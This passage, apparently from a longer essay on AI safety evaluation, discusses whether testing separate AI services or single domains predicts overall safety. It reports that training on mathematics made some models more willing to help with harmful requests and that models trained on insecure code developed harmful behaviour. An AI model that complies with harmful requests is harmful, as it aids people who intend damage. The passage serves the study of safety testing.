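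This is less reassuring if the services are powerful or work together. One critic Hanson quotes argued that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure that it is safe by itself. Tests of separate parts can also miss problems that arise only in combination. A lip reader and a face recogniser might each pass every test, yet together they could identify a person filmed from across the street and transcribe what they said in a private conversation.

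A test of a general model in one domain could be informative about other domains, but the evidence suggests treating a good result with caution. Training on mathematics made Ren and colleagues' models more likely to comply with harmful requests, so a safety test done before that training would have been out of date afterwards. Testers of the models trained on insecure code would have missed part of the problem if they had checked only ordinary conversation before the training, or only the code after it.

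A bad safety result in one domain may carry over to others more often than a good one. If a model behaves harmfully because of a general tendency, the same tendency could appear in other domains, so testers have good reason to look for it there. A model that behaves well on programming tasks, however, may just have had more safety training on programming. None of these writers measured how well safety results in one domain predict results in another. The answer is probably different for tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests, than for skills, such as finding flaws in software.
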